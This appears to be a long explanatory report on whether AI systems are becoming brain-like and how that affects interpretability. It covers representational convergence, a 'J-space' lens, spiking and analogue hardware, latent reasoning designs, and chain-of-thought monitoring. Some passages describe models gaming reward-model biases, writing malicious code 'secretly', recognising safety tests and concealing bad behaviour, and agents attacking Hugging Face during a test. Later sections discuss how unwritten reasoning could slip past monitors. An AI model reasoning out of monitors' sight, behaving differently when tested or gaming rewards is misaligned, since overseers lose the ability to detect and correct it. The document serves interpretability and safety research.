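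The plateau is the better-supported finding, because Gokce and Schrimpf trained their models under controlled conditions, whereas Linsley and colleagues compared models that other people had built in many different ways. Neither study supports the idea that better vision models automatically become more like the brain. Linsley and colleagues describe the newer models' strategies as "often inscrutable", though they didn't measure this with anything like the five checks. If they are right, vision models became harder to understand while becoming less like the brain, which is the opposite of what people worried about brain-like AI would expect.

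*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on language models. It compares them with the human language network, the brain areas that specialise in understanding and producing language. The study used models of eight sizes and five sets of brain recordings, testing each model at 34 points during training, up to about 300 billion tokens. Alignment with the brain recordings followed formal competence, meaning knowledge of the rules of a language, more closely than functional competence, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world. The link between capability and alignment weakened as the models became more capable.

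This doesn't mean that the models lost their ability to handle grammar. People use other parts of the brain for much of their reasoning, so there is no particular reason to expect that learning to reason would make a model look more like the language network. The model's new abilities might resemble those other areas, or they might not resemble the brain at all.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives more evidence for the connection with grammar. During training, a difference appeared in how well OLMo-2 7B predicted activity in the two halves of the brain. The difference grew with the model's scores on tests of grammar, but not with its scores on arithmetic or matching brackets. The difference appeared later in French and Chinese, which the model also learned later because its training text was mostly English. Two models from another family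 gave the same result for English.

The shared part also seems useful. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compared models trained to lose their brain alignment with similar models that kept it. Those that kept it did significantly better on language tests, and increasing alignment also appeared to improve language skills. These results are compatible with the puzzle study, where the brain-like heads contributed little, because reading a sentence and solving a puzzle can depend on different parts of a model.

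### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for convergence. It proposes that as networks improve, they come to represent data in the same way, because they are all modelling the same world. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

Their measure compares neighbours. For each picture $i$, take the $k$ pictures that model A represents most similarly, $N_A(i)$, and do the same for model B. The score is the average overlap across all $n$ pictures:

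$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10 and the models share three neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more like those of vision models when the two were compared on captions and their matching pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that many representations can support one task but few can support many tasks, so fewer are available to general-purpose models.

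They extended the idea to brains, but relied on earlier studies for this. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models and brains share an ideal representation, whatever pushes models towards it should also improve their match with the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau is hard to reconcile with that prediction, at least for vision.

Even convergence among models is less certain than it was in 2024. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the connection between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets this work as suggesting that some of the apparent agreement may come from the growing number of possible chance correlations rather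 than from a shared picture of reality. Models can also group images similarly for different reasons. If cows nearly always appear on grass, a cow detector and a grass detector will group photographs in nearly the same way.

The representations in AI models have partly converged with those in the brain. Training produces similarities, particularly in early vision and grammar, but the evidence doesn't show that they keep growing as models become more capable. Researchers can also increase them deliberately. For example, Linsley and colleagues improved the match with inferior temporal (IT) cortex by training models to use the parts of a picture that people use.

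### A global workspace in language models

An AI model can also resemble the brain in how it uses its representations. Global workspace theory starts from the fact that most of the brain's work happens without our awareness. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and we become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The workspace holds only a little at a time. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed the theory into a model of the brain's neurons. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory.

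Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They started with representations that a model could put into words, and found them with a method called the Jacobian lens. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list of numbers in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The researchers calculated how a small change to that list would affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

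$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, whether or not it says them this time. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It just counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

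Usually only a few of these word-like representations are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the states that such small combinations can produce the J-space, and they report that it has five properties of a workspace:

- The model can report what is in it.
- Instructions can change what it holds.
- The model uses it for reasoning in several steps.
- The same content can serve many different tasks.
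- Most of the model's processing happens outside it.

When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

The J-space resembles the brain's workspace mainly in function. The brain's workspace sends information back to the specialised processes through loops, whereas everything in the J-space happens in one forward pass. Transformers also have no clearly separate input processors, and the researchers couldn't tell whether ideas compete to enter the J-space as sharply as they compete to enter the brain's workspace.

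Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two of the three scientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say they exchanged several rounds of questions with the company while it was still revising its report, and that their questions prompted some of the changes. They are therefore well informed, but they didn't replicate the work independently. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that outsiders can use the method but falls far short of confirming all five properties.

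Here, likeness to the brain may make the system easier to understand. The wording check is about how much reasoning a model does in readable text, and the lens recovers some of the reasoning missing from that text. In a model trained to exploit biases in how other models scored its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In one that tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out bad behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed, so the lens can also help with the prediction check.

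But the basic lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so a harmful habit that had become automatic might never appear there. A suspicious reading is therefore stronger evidence of danger than an unsuspicious one is of safety.

### Architecture and learning

Brain research influenced the design of neural networks. The repeated local filters in convolutional networks come partly from the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to edges in small patches of the visual field. The transformer's attention step has only a loose connection with human attention. Both select some information over the rest, but the transformer does this by calculating weighted averages over tokens. Linsley and colleagues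 note that the transformer's designers built it to suit the parallel processing of graphics chips.

In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo describes how the two fields diverged. He is a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The neuroscientist Renato Duarte reaches a similar view in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), where he analyses which papers in each field cite the other. He finds that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. AI mostly supplies neuroscience with tools, and much of what it takes in return is classical concepts. Duarte calls the resemblance between modern networks and the brain "now mostly conceptual".

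Engineers can also use operations that biological networks don't have. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives the example of the gates in LSTMs, an older kind of network that multiplies signals by learned values to control what it remembers. Mainstream networks also leave out the feedback connections that are important in primate vision, partly because these are hard to run efficiently on graphics chips. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues, including Sussillo, called for investment in research that joins neuroscience and AI, which suggests that ordinary engineering was not already making AI more like the brain.

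AI architectures are not generally becoming more like the brain. However, some newer designs loop their internal state or reason without writing words, which could move part of the field closer to the brain.

AI systems are also not becoming more brain-like in how they learn. Large models still learn by backpropagation rather than by the local changes that synapses seem to rely on. Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020) describes the mathematical methods behind most artificial networks as difficult or impossible for biology. Some researchers think the brain might approximate these methods, but even then the training would be very different. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 1,700 years to get through the 300 billion tokens in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study. Developers also normally freeze a model's weights after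 training, while people go on learning. Training a model on brain recordings does not necessarily make the way it learns more like the brain's.

Making transformers larger will therefore not give them the brain's feedback loops, spikes or lifelong learning. A developer has to add each of these deliberately, and can consider beforehand how it would affect each of the five checks.

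## What can be read from brains, spiking networks and analogue hardware

A brain-like program on an ordinary computer would do well on the access check, unlike a living brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much perfect access helps by applying neuroscience methods to a computer chip.

### A chip with nothing hidden

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had removed the packaging, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (the chip's switches) connect. A simulator based on this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to run the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as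 if they were an animal's behaviours.

They began with lesions, the deliberate damage biologists use to find out what a part does. They jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one game for another 186. Those 186 carry out small general operations, such as adding two digits, and presumably mattered to one game because of what it happened to need while starting up. Calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be misleading.

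Next, Jonas and Kording measured each transistor's tuning by plotting how often it switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel. Physiologists often do the same with neurons, plotting how strongly a neuron fires against some feature of what the animal sees. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses. The paper shows five of them, none of which was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness.

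Some of the other analyses produced correct findings. One reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that distinguishes reading memory from writing to it. Another tested whether activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

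None of the methods recovered the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves or combines some numbers, and starts again. Unlike von Neumann's example of visual analogy, the 6502 certainly has a short description, but the methods didn't find it. The chip should also have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

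Complete data therefore don't guarantee understanding. Access is still useful, though, because it allows more than Jonas and Kording tried. They ran whole games, and they acknowledge that they would have learned more from the lesions if they had also controlled the exact code that the chip was executing. If the program had only done addition, a broken adder would have been fairly obvious. Interpretability researchers can run experiments like this on a neural network by comparing prompts that differ in one word or by setting an activation to any value. But two of their most common methods closely resemble ones that failed on the chip. Collecting the passages that activate a feature most strongly is a kind of tuning curve, and silencing a unit is a lesion.

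### What wiring diagrams explain

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* offers a biological version of the same test. Its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between all of them. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* argued that such maps might not be sufficient for understanding a nervous system but were probably necessary. In 2019, the review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concluded that the worm's physical connections could not predict how its nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

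One reason is that the diagram leaves out some of the signals between neurons. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time, recorded the responses of the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. Using mutant worms, the researchers traced part of the difference to chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of one class of these signals. The network is dense, and several of its main hubs are neurons that biologists had barely studied.

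Wiring diagrams have had partial successes too. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that control whether the worm moves forwards or backwards. Without any stimulus, the simulated network settles into a state that favours forward movement, which agrees with an earlier finding about the worm. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in that map the same simple spiking rule, and their model correctly predicted which neurons would help the fly to start feeding when it tasted sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings from tens of thousands of the same neurons. Together, the map and recordings showed that cells with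 similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, a useful general rule that falls well short of explaining how a mouse recognises anything.

The worm's missing signals are much less of a problem for a brain-like program. Every influence that one simulated neuron has on another must appear in the code or the weights, including any imitation of wireless signalling that the builders add. Investigators would therefore have a complete list of connections, though they might not know what each one is for.

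### What software gives investigators

An artificial network on an ordinary computer gives its investigators at least five things that a brain does not:

- **Every weight and activation.** They can read all of them exactly, without disturbing the system.
- **Exact copies.** They can damage one copy and keep the original, or run a thousand experiments at once. Two animals never have quite the same brain or the same history.
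- **Repeatable runs.** The same state and input give the same output once engineers fix any random choices. Small rounding differences can creep in on graphics chips, which may add numbers in a different order each time, but engineers can remove these at some cost in speed.
- **A known training objective.** The developers wrote down the error that training reduced. Nobody has an equivalent formula for the brain.
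- **Known data.** The developers can check whether the system ever saw a particular document.

Brain-like designs put these advantages at risk. Two of them, the objective and the data, depend on how the system learns. A machine that learned from its own experience would have no training set to inspect unless somebody recorded that experience, and one that changed its connections by local rules might not be reducing any single error. The other three depend on what the system runs on, and people who expect brain-like AI to be unreadable are often thinking of spikes.

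### How a spiking neuron works

The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running voltage. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, write it as three steps, which in simplified form are:

$$U_t = H_{t-1} + I_t$$

$$S_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } U_t \geq \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$H_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S_t = 1 \\ \beta U_t & \text{if } S_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

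At each moment $t$, the neuron adds the new input $I_t$ to the voltage left over from before, $H_{t-1}$. If the total $U_t$ reaches the threshold $\theta$, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage goes back to zero. If not, the voltage leaks down to a fraction $\beta$ of $U_t$.

Suppose the threshold is 1, half of the voltage leaks away at each step, and the neuron receives three pulses of 0.6 in a row. The first takes the voltage to 0.6, which leaks to 0.3. The second takes it to 0.9, which leaks to 0.45. The third takes it to 1.05, and the neuron fires. If only the timing changes, so that one empty step separates the same pulses, they take the voltage to 0.6, 0.75 and about 0.79, and the neuron does not fire. More pulses at that spacing would not make it fire either, because the voltage can never get above 0.8.

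An explanation of a spiking network may therefore have to cover when neurons fire as well as how often. Over ten time steps, a neuron that can fire at most once per step has 11 possible spike counts but 1,024 possible firing patterns. Investigators can replace each pattern with its count and treat the network much like an ordinary one if later neurons respond only to the count (rate coding), but not if the exact pattern matters (temporal coding). *Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes theoretical work on both kinds of coding, so a design described only as using spikes could rely on either.

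Spiking networks are hard to read partly because they have so many possible patterns, and partly because moving one pulse by a single step can decide whether the next neuron fires. An ordinary activation stored in 16 bits also has many possible values (65,536), but values as close as 0.50 and 0.51 usually have almost the same effect, so an investigator can group them.

The all-or-nothing threshold also creates a problem for some existing tools. The Jacobian lens, for example, works by calculating how a very small change inside a model affects its output. In a spiking neuron, a very small change usually has no effect and occasionally adds or removes a whole spike, so the slope is either zero or undefined. Engineers who directly train spiking networks get round this by using a smooth substitute for the threshold. Investigators could do the same, but even with perfect access to the network,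 they would then be studying an approximation.

### Is asynchronous activity harder to interpret?

The best-known version of the worry that spiking networks would be harder to understand comes from *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The post mainly defends today's networks against the charge that their design makes them needlessly opaque, partly by comparing them with two more brain-like alternatives. The first is a network of spiking neurons that learn from the relative timing of their spikes. These neurons are asynchronous, meaning that each fires when it is ready instead of following a common clock, and 1a3orn argues that asynchronous systems are nearly always much harder to interpret. The second is an analogue device that holds its weights in physical artificial neurons, where just reading the strength of a connection could take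 a huge amount of work.

Engineers who debug ordinary software have good reason to agree with the first point, because when several processes run without a common clock, a fault may appear only when two events happen in a particular order, and then disappear when someone tries to reproduce it. But a spiking network need not have this problem. A simulation on an ordinary computer moves every neuron forward one step at a time, and it can log each spike, save the state and run again.

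*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) used such a log to study a spiking image classifier that the researchers had trained. The classifier had 11.2 million weights and correctly identified 72% of the pictures in a test with 100 categories. The researchers showed it 10,000 pictures for four steps each and recorded exactly whether each neuron they studied spiked at each step, which gave 40,000 entries per neuron. For each of these neurons, they then looked for neurons in the previous layer whose spikes coincided with its own more often than chance would explain, and treated these as its input group.

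A neuron's chance of firing stayed low until enough of its input group fired together, then rose roughly in a straight line as more of them did. This curve has nearly the same shape as the function many ordinary artificial units use to replace negative values with zero, and the researchers report a similar curve in the visual cortex of mice. The neurons reliably indicated the picture's category only in the rare moments when a large part of the group fired at once. If that holds more widely, spiking networks could be easier to study, because investigators could concentrate on a few informative events.

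The study is good evidence that spikes don't prevent access, but much weaker evidence that researchers can explain a spiking network. Its main results are correlations, and Jonas and Kording found structured correlations among their chip's transistors without learning what the transistors did. The study's researchers say they still need to combine their method with experiments that alter the groups, which the prediction check requires. They have tested the method only on fairly small vision networks, and their classifier ran in fixed steps, so the result doesn't address 1a3orn's point about systems with no common clock.

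Asynchronous chips make the access check harder to pass. To replay a run exactly, investigators would need either a chip that always handles events in the same order or a time-stamped record of every spike, and recording the spikes could slow the chip or change its timing. They may be able to avoid this problem by studying a synchronous version of the network. Xu and colleagues designed a spike coding that works in both synchronous and asynchronous modes. If the two modes give the same outputs, an explanation of the synchronous version should also apply to the asynchronous one.

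### Spiking language models

Engineers made most of the spiking language models of 2025 and 2026 by converting ordinary models. *SpikeLLM* (2025) adapted models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and *SpikingBrain* (2025) produced models with 7 and 76 billion. In *LAS*, Chen, Song and Sun propose a conversion they describe as lossless. Xu and colleagues add spikes to existing models of up to 14 billion weights without further training.

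The spikes in these models can be much easier to interpret than those in a brain. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) rounds each activation to a whole number and then sends its binary digits one after another. The number 5 is 0000101 in binary, so the unit fires only at the steps that stand for 4 and 1. The receiving hardware doubles or halves each contribution according to its step and adds them up, which gives the same result as multiplying by 5. Pan and colleagues call the whole numbers and the spikes "mathematically isomorphic". An investigator can convert these spikes back into the whole-number activations without losing anything, so their timing needs no separate explanation.

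Other parts of the conversion may matter more than the spikes. SpikingBrain2.0 started from Qwen3-4B, an open model, and kept more than 95% of its average performance on general tests. But Pan and colleagues replaced the attention step in 35 of the 36 layers and trained the model further. In 26 of those layers, the model now relies mainly on a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text instead of attending to every token. An explanation of Qwen3-4B might therefore not apply to the converted model. Explanations should carry over better with Xu and colleagues' method, because it leaves the original design in place apart from rounding.

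Few of these models run on brain-like hardware. The *SpikingBrain* team used graphics chips from the Chinese company MetaX. Pan and colleagues estimate from a simulation that a specialised chip could cut the power needed for the main calculations by almost half, but they say that neuromorphic hardware is not yet widely available. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with only 370 million weights to a neuromorphic chip. Their preliminary results suggest up to three times the speed of transformer-based models on a small graphics chip, for half the energy. In a survey of the field, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) still list combining spikes with large general-purpose models among its four critical challenges.

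*Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (2025) goes further and argues that turning a language model's behaviour into spike trains aids interpretability, because researchers can then study it with the tools of computational neuroscience. A faithful conversion can't add information that the original activations lacked, so it would help only if these tools were better than the ones interpretability researchers already use. The microprocessor study is a reason to doubt that they are better until somebody shows it on a system whose workings are already known.

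The case for spiking networks is mainly about energy. Furber (2026), in *Large spiking AI systems*, blames the unsustainable energy needs of large AI systems on a "deathly embrace" between AI algorithms and graphics chips. If energy limits tighten, developers will have a stronger motive to switch to hardware that is harder to read.

### Knowledge tied to one device

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, described the most extreme kind of hardware under the name "mortal computation". On an ordinary computer, software is separate from hardware, so the same weights work on any suitable machine and aren't lost when one fails. Hinton considered giving up that separation to save energy. The learned weights would then work only in the device that learned them, and the computation "dies with the hardware", as he put it in a passage quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*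 (2024).

In a digital chip, a weight is a number in memory, and the processor spends energy fetching and multiplying it. In an analogue device, the weight can be a physical property, such as how easily a component lets current through (its conductance, $G$). If the inputs are voltages $V_1, V_2, \dots, V_n$, each component passes a current of $G_iV_i$, and the currents add up where the wires meet:

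$$I = G_1V_1 + G_2V_2 + \dots + G_nV_n$$

This is the same weighted sum that an artificial unit calculates, but the physics of the circuit does the arithmetic.

The drawback is that no two components are made exactly alike. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a learning system can compensate for these differences, but it then becomes specialised for one physical device. Suppose a connection needs an effective strength of 0.6. On device A, the component passes 10% less current than its setting should give, so learning raises the setting to about 0.67. On device B, the component passes 20% more, so the right setting is 0.5. Copying A's setting to B would give an effective strength of 0.8, a third too high. Copying a large network this way would introduce millions of such errors.

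A mortal system would fail most of the access check. Even if investigators could read every setting, they would need to know the quirks of every component to work out what the device was computing. They couldn't restore the system after a damaging experiment or give a copy to another laboratory, and electrical noise would make each run slightly different. They could train a digital network to imitate the device's outputs, but the imitation might reach the same answers in a different way, so an explanation of one might not apply to the other.

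1a3orn's argument is therefore much stronger for analogue devices than for spikes. The same spiking network can be fully readable in a simulation and almost unreadable in an analogue device that learned its own weights:

| | Simulation on an ordinary computer | Asynchronous digital chip | Analogue device that learned its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every weight | Yes | Yes, if engineers can read the chip's memory | Only by measuring each component |
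| Record all activity | Yes | Only with a log of every spike | Only where the device has sensors |
| Make an exact copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeat a run exactly | Yes | Only if the order of events is fixed or recorded | No |

These ratings are inferred from how each kind of hardware works, because nobody has run the comparison on one capable network. They suggest that loss of access depends mainly on the hardware and only slightly on how closely the network's design follows the brain. A transformer that learned its weights on an analogue device would have the same access problem, while a digital emulation of a whole human brain would pass the access check, however badly it did on the other four checks. Hardware can also help investigators, and some researchers have proposed physically local connections for that purpose.

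Analogue hardware doesn't have to be mortal either. Developers can train a network digitally, load the weights into an analogue device and keep the digital version as a master copy. The device will differ slightly from the master, and Shankar and colleagues list this variability among the problems engineers are still working on, but investigators could still read the master and compare the device with it. A developer who claims to have kept this access can demonstrate it by loading the system onto a second device and showing that it gives the same answers.

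## Feedback loops and reasoning that is not in words

The brain is full of feedback connections, which carry activity from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Engineers can build such loops on ordinary chips, so a design that uses them can still do well on the access check. Loops cause trouble on the wording check, because a system with them can work through a long problem without writing anything people can read. One leading commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reportedly already uses feedback loops.

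### Why transformers write down their reasoning

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps it can do in a row. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers at around 100 for today's leading models. Suppose each layer could do one step of a calculation, and a problem needed 250 steps, each depending on the one before. A model with 100 layers would run out of layers after step 100. It could still finish if it wrote down its intermediate result, read it back in at the first layer, and did the same again after step 200.

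The model can also use its earlier work through attention, which draws on activations from earlier tokens. But each layer can draw only on what the layer below it produced, so this information moves forwards through the tokens and up through the layers, and it can get from the last layer back to the first only as text.

Text also limits how much information a model can pass from one step to the next. The language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token can carry at most 16 bits. The internal state behind that token is a list of 5,280 numbers, which takes up 84,480 bits at 16 bits per number. Much of that is probably redundant, but the gap explains why researchers want to feed the numbers back directly.

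A model that does this uses recurrence, and its intermediate reasoning becomes latent, meaning it stays in internal numbers and never appears as text. People who worry about latent reasoning often call these numbers "neuralese".

Findings about the brain partly motivated both designs. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites brain-imaging studies in which the language network stayed largely inactive while people reasoned. Geiping and colleagues point out that much human thought happens in recurrent firing patterns before a person speaks. The two designs put the loop in different places.

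### Coconut: feeding back a state instead of a word

Hao and colleagues call their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". They started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and gave it two modes. In writing mode, the last layer produces a list of numbers, $h_t$, and the model uses it to choose a token, $x_{t+1}$. The list of numbers that stands for that token, $e(x_{t+1})$, is the next input. In latent mode, the model skips the token and uses $h_t$ itself:

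$$\text{next input} = \begin{cases} e(x_{t+1}) & \text{in writing mode} \\ h_t & \text{in latent mode} \end{cases}$$

Each $h_t$ that goes back in this way is a "continuous thought". Coconut learns to use them in stages. Take a maths problem with three written steps of working, and let two continuous thoughts replace each step:

1. Train the model on the question, all three written steps and the answer.
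2. Replace the first written step with two continuous thoughts and train again.
3. Replace the second step in the same way, and then the third, until only six continuous thoughts stand between the question and the answer.

Training measures error only on the text that remains, so it doesn't push a continuous thought to mean the same as the sentence it replaced. Hao and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the model might find a better representation than human language, but it's a drawback for anyone who wants to read the reasoning.

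They tested Coconut on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they wrote themselves. ProsQA gives the model statements that link invented categories, such as "lempus" and "grimpus", and the model has to find a chain of statements that leads to the right conclusion. They also trained versions without the loop:

| Version | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
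| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's staged training, with identical filler tokens in place of continuous thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's staged training, with nothing in their place | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Almost all of the improvement on ProsQA came from the staged training rather than the loop, since the versions with no loop (the last two rows) did nearly as well. On GSM8K, the loop scored 10 percentage points higher than the filler tokens, but written reasoning still did better. The model also needed human reasoning to learn from. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained it to use continuous thoughts from the start, it scored only 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the version that gave just an answer.

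### Recurrent depth: repeating a block of layers

Geiping and colleagues put the loop inside the stack of layers. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion weights and trained on about 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers, in three groups: two that read the text ($P$), four that repeat ($R$) and two that produce the next token ($C$). For an input $x$ and $r$ repetitions, it computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

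where $s_0$ is random and $p$ is the list of probabilities for the next token. Every repetition sees the input $e$ again as well as the result of the previous one. With 32 repetitions the model passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers before it writes a token. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, so users can choose it afterwards.

On GSM8K, Huginn scored zero with one repetition and between 34.8% and 42.1% with 32, depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the model has learned to rely on repetition. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without the loop on 180 billion tokens. It scored about 2%, against 9% to 10% for the looped version at the same point in training. The loop therefore seems to matter, although the looped version also did far more computation per token.

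Repetition helped less with tasks that depend on recall. On a set of common-sense questions, Huginn was close to its best after eight repetitions. On a set of science questions, it scored 38.2% from memory and 49.2% when given a relevant fact.

Such a model doesn't necessarily do all its reasoning silently. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples, so Huginn wrote out its steps as well as looping before each token. A model also may not use the loop it was designed with. In one failed training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous repetition and did no better with 32 repetitions than with one.

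Later models have extended both designs. CODI (2025) trains a model with continuous thoughts to match the internal states of a model that writes its reasoning. Ouro (2025) is a language model that runs through its layers four times. *LoopFormer* and *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) add ways to vary the number of repetitions, and *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) aims to make the repeated layers more effective.

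But the number of loops hasn't risen steadily. According to an AI-generated literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, Huginn's average of 32 loops is still the highest among larger looped models, and Loopie, a 20-billion-weight model from July 2026, uses two. Computing demands are one likely reason. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), whose subtitle recommends looping only once, points out that every extra loop makes the model slower and, in standard implementations, requires more memory.

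### How much reasoning goes unwritten

One measure in the wording check is the longest series of internal steps a system can take without writing anything. Counting layers gives a rough figure:

- An ordinary leading model has about 100.
- Huginn has 132 with 32 repetitions and 260 with 64, the most that the researchers tried on their benchmark questions.
- Coconut with six continuous thoughts makes seven passes through the stack, or 84 layers if the starting point is the 12-layer version of GPT-2.

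By this measure, Coconut, which replaces its written reasoning entirely, has less hidden depth than a large ordinary transformer. A design with loops is therefore not necessarily harder to read than one without. According to the forum post, a 32-layer model that loops twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs once, and might be slightly easier to monitor because using the same weights twice limits what the model can do.

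Loops pose a problem because their number is easy to change. A developer who wants an ordinary transformer to be ten times deeper has to train a new and much more expensive one, whereas the owner of a looped model may be able to deepen it by raising a setting. Huginn kept working with 64 loops even though it had rarely used so many in training. An assessor should therefore ask how many loops the model uses and the largest number at which it still improves.

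Researchers have not agreed on how much hidden depth is too much. The forum post quotes a proposal by Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, that a model still relies mainly on text if no path through it goes more than 100,000 operations without passing through words. He estimated that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so his limit would allow 250 passes without words. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objected that limiting depth doesn't restrict a system much unless the limit is very low, and he called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

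The limited evidence suggests that Irving is right to worry about modest increases. The post's writer helped measure how long a task models can do without written reasoning, and found that having 1.3 times as many layers doubled that length. If that ratio held, a model with twice as many layers could do tasks about six times as long. The writer isn't confident in the exact ratio, though, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

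### When the written reasoning can be trusted

Hidden depth matters because developers now use written reasoning for safety. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads what a model writes while it works and looks for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published the position paper in July 2025.

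*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that when a task is hard enough, a model has to write down some of its reasoning to complete it, which gives a monitor something to read. Developers could lose this by changing how they train models, for example by changing what they reward, or by adopting latent reasoning. The paper proposes asking a capable language model to rate written reasoning on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer).

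Monitoring has already been useful. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Ryan Greenblatt, who led an outside investigation for Redwood Research, said that a lack of written reasoning "would have greatly undermined" it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

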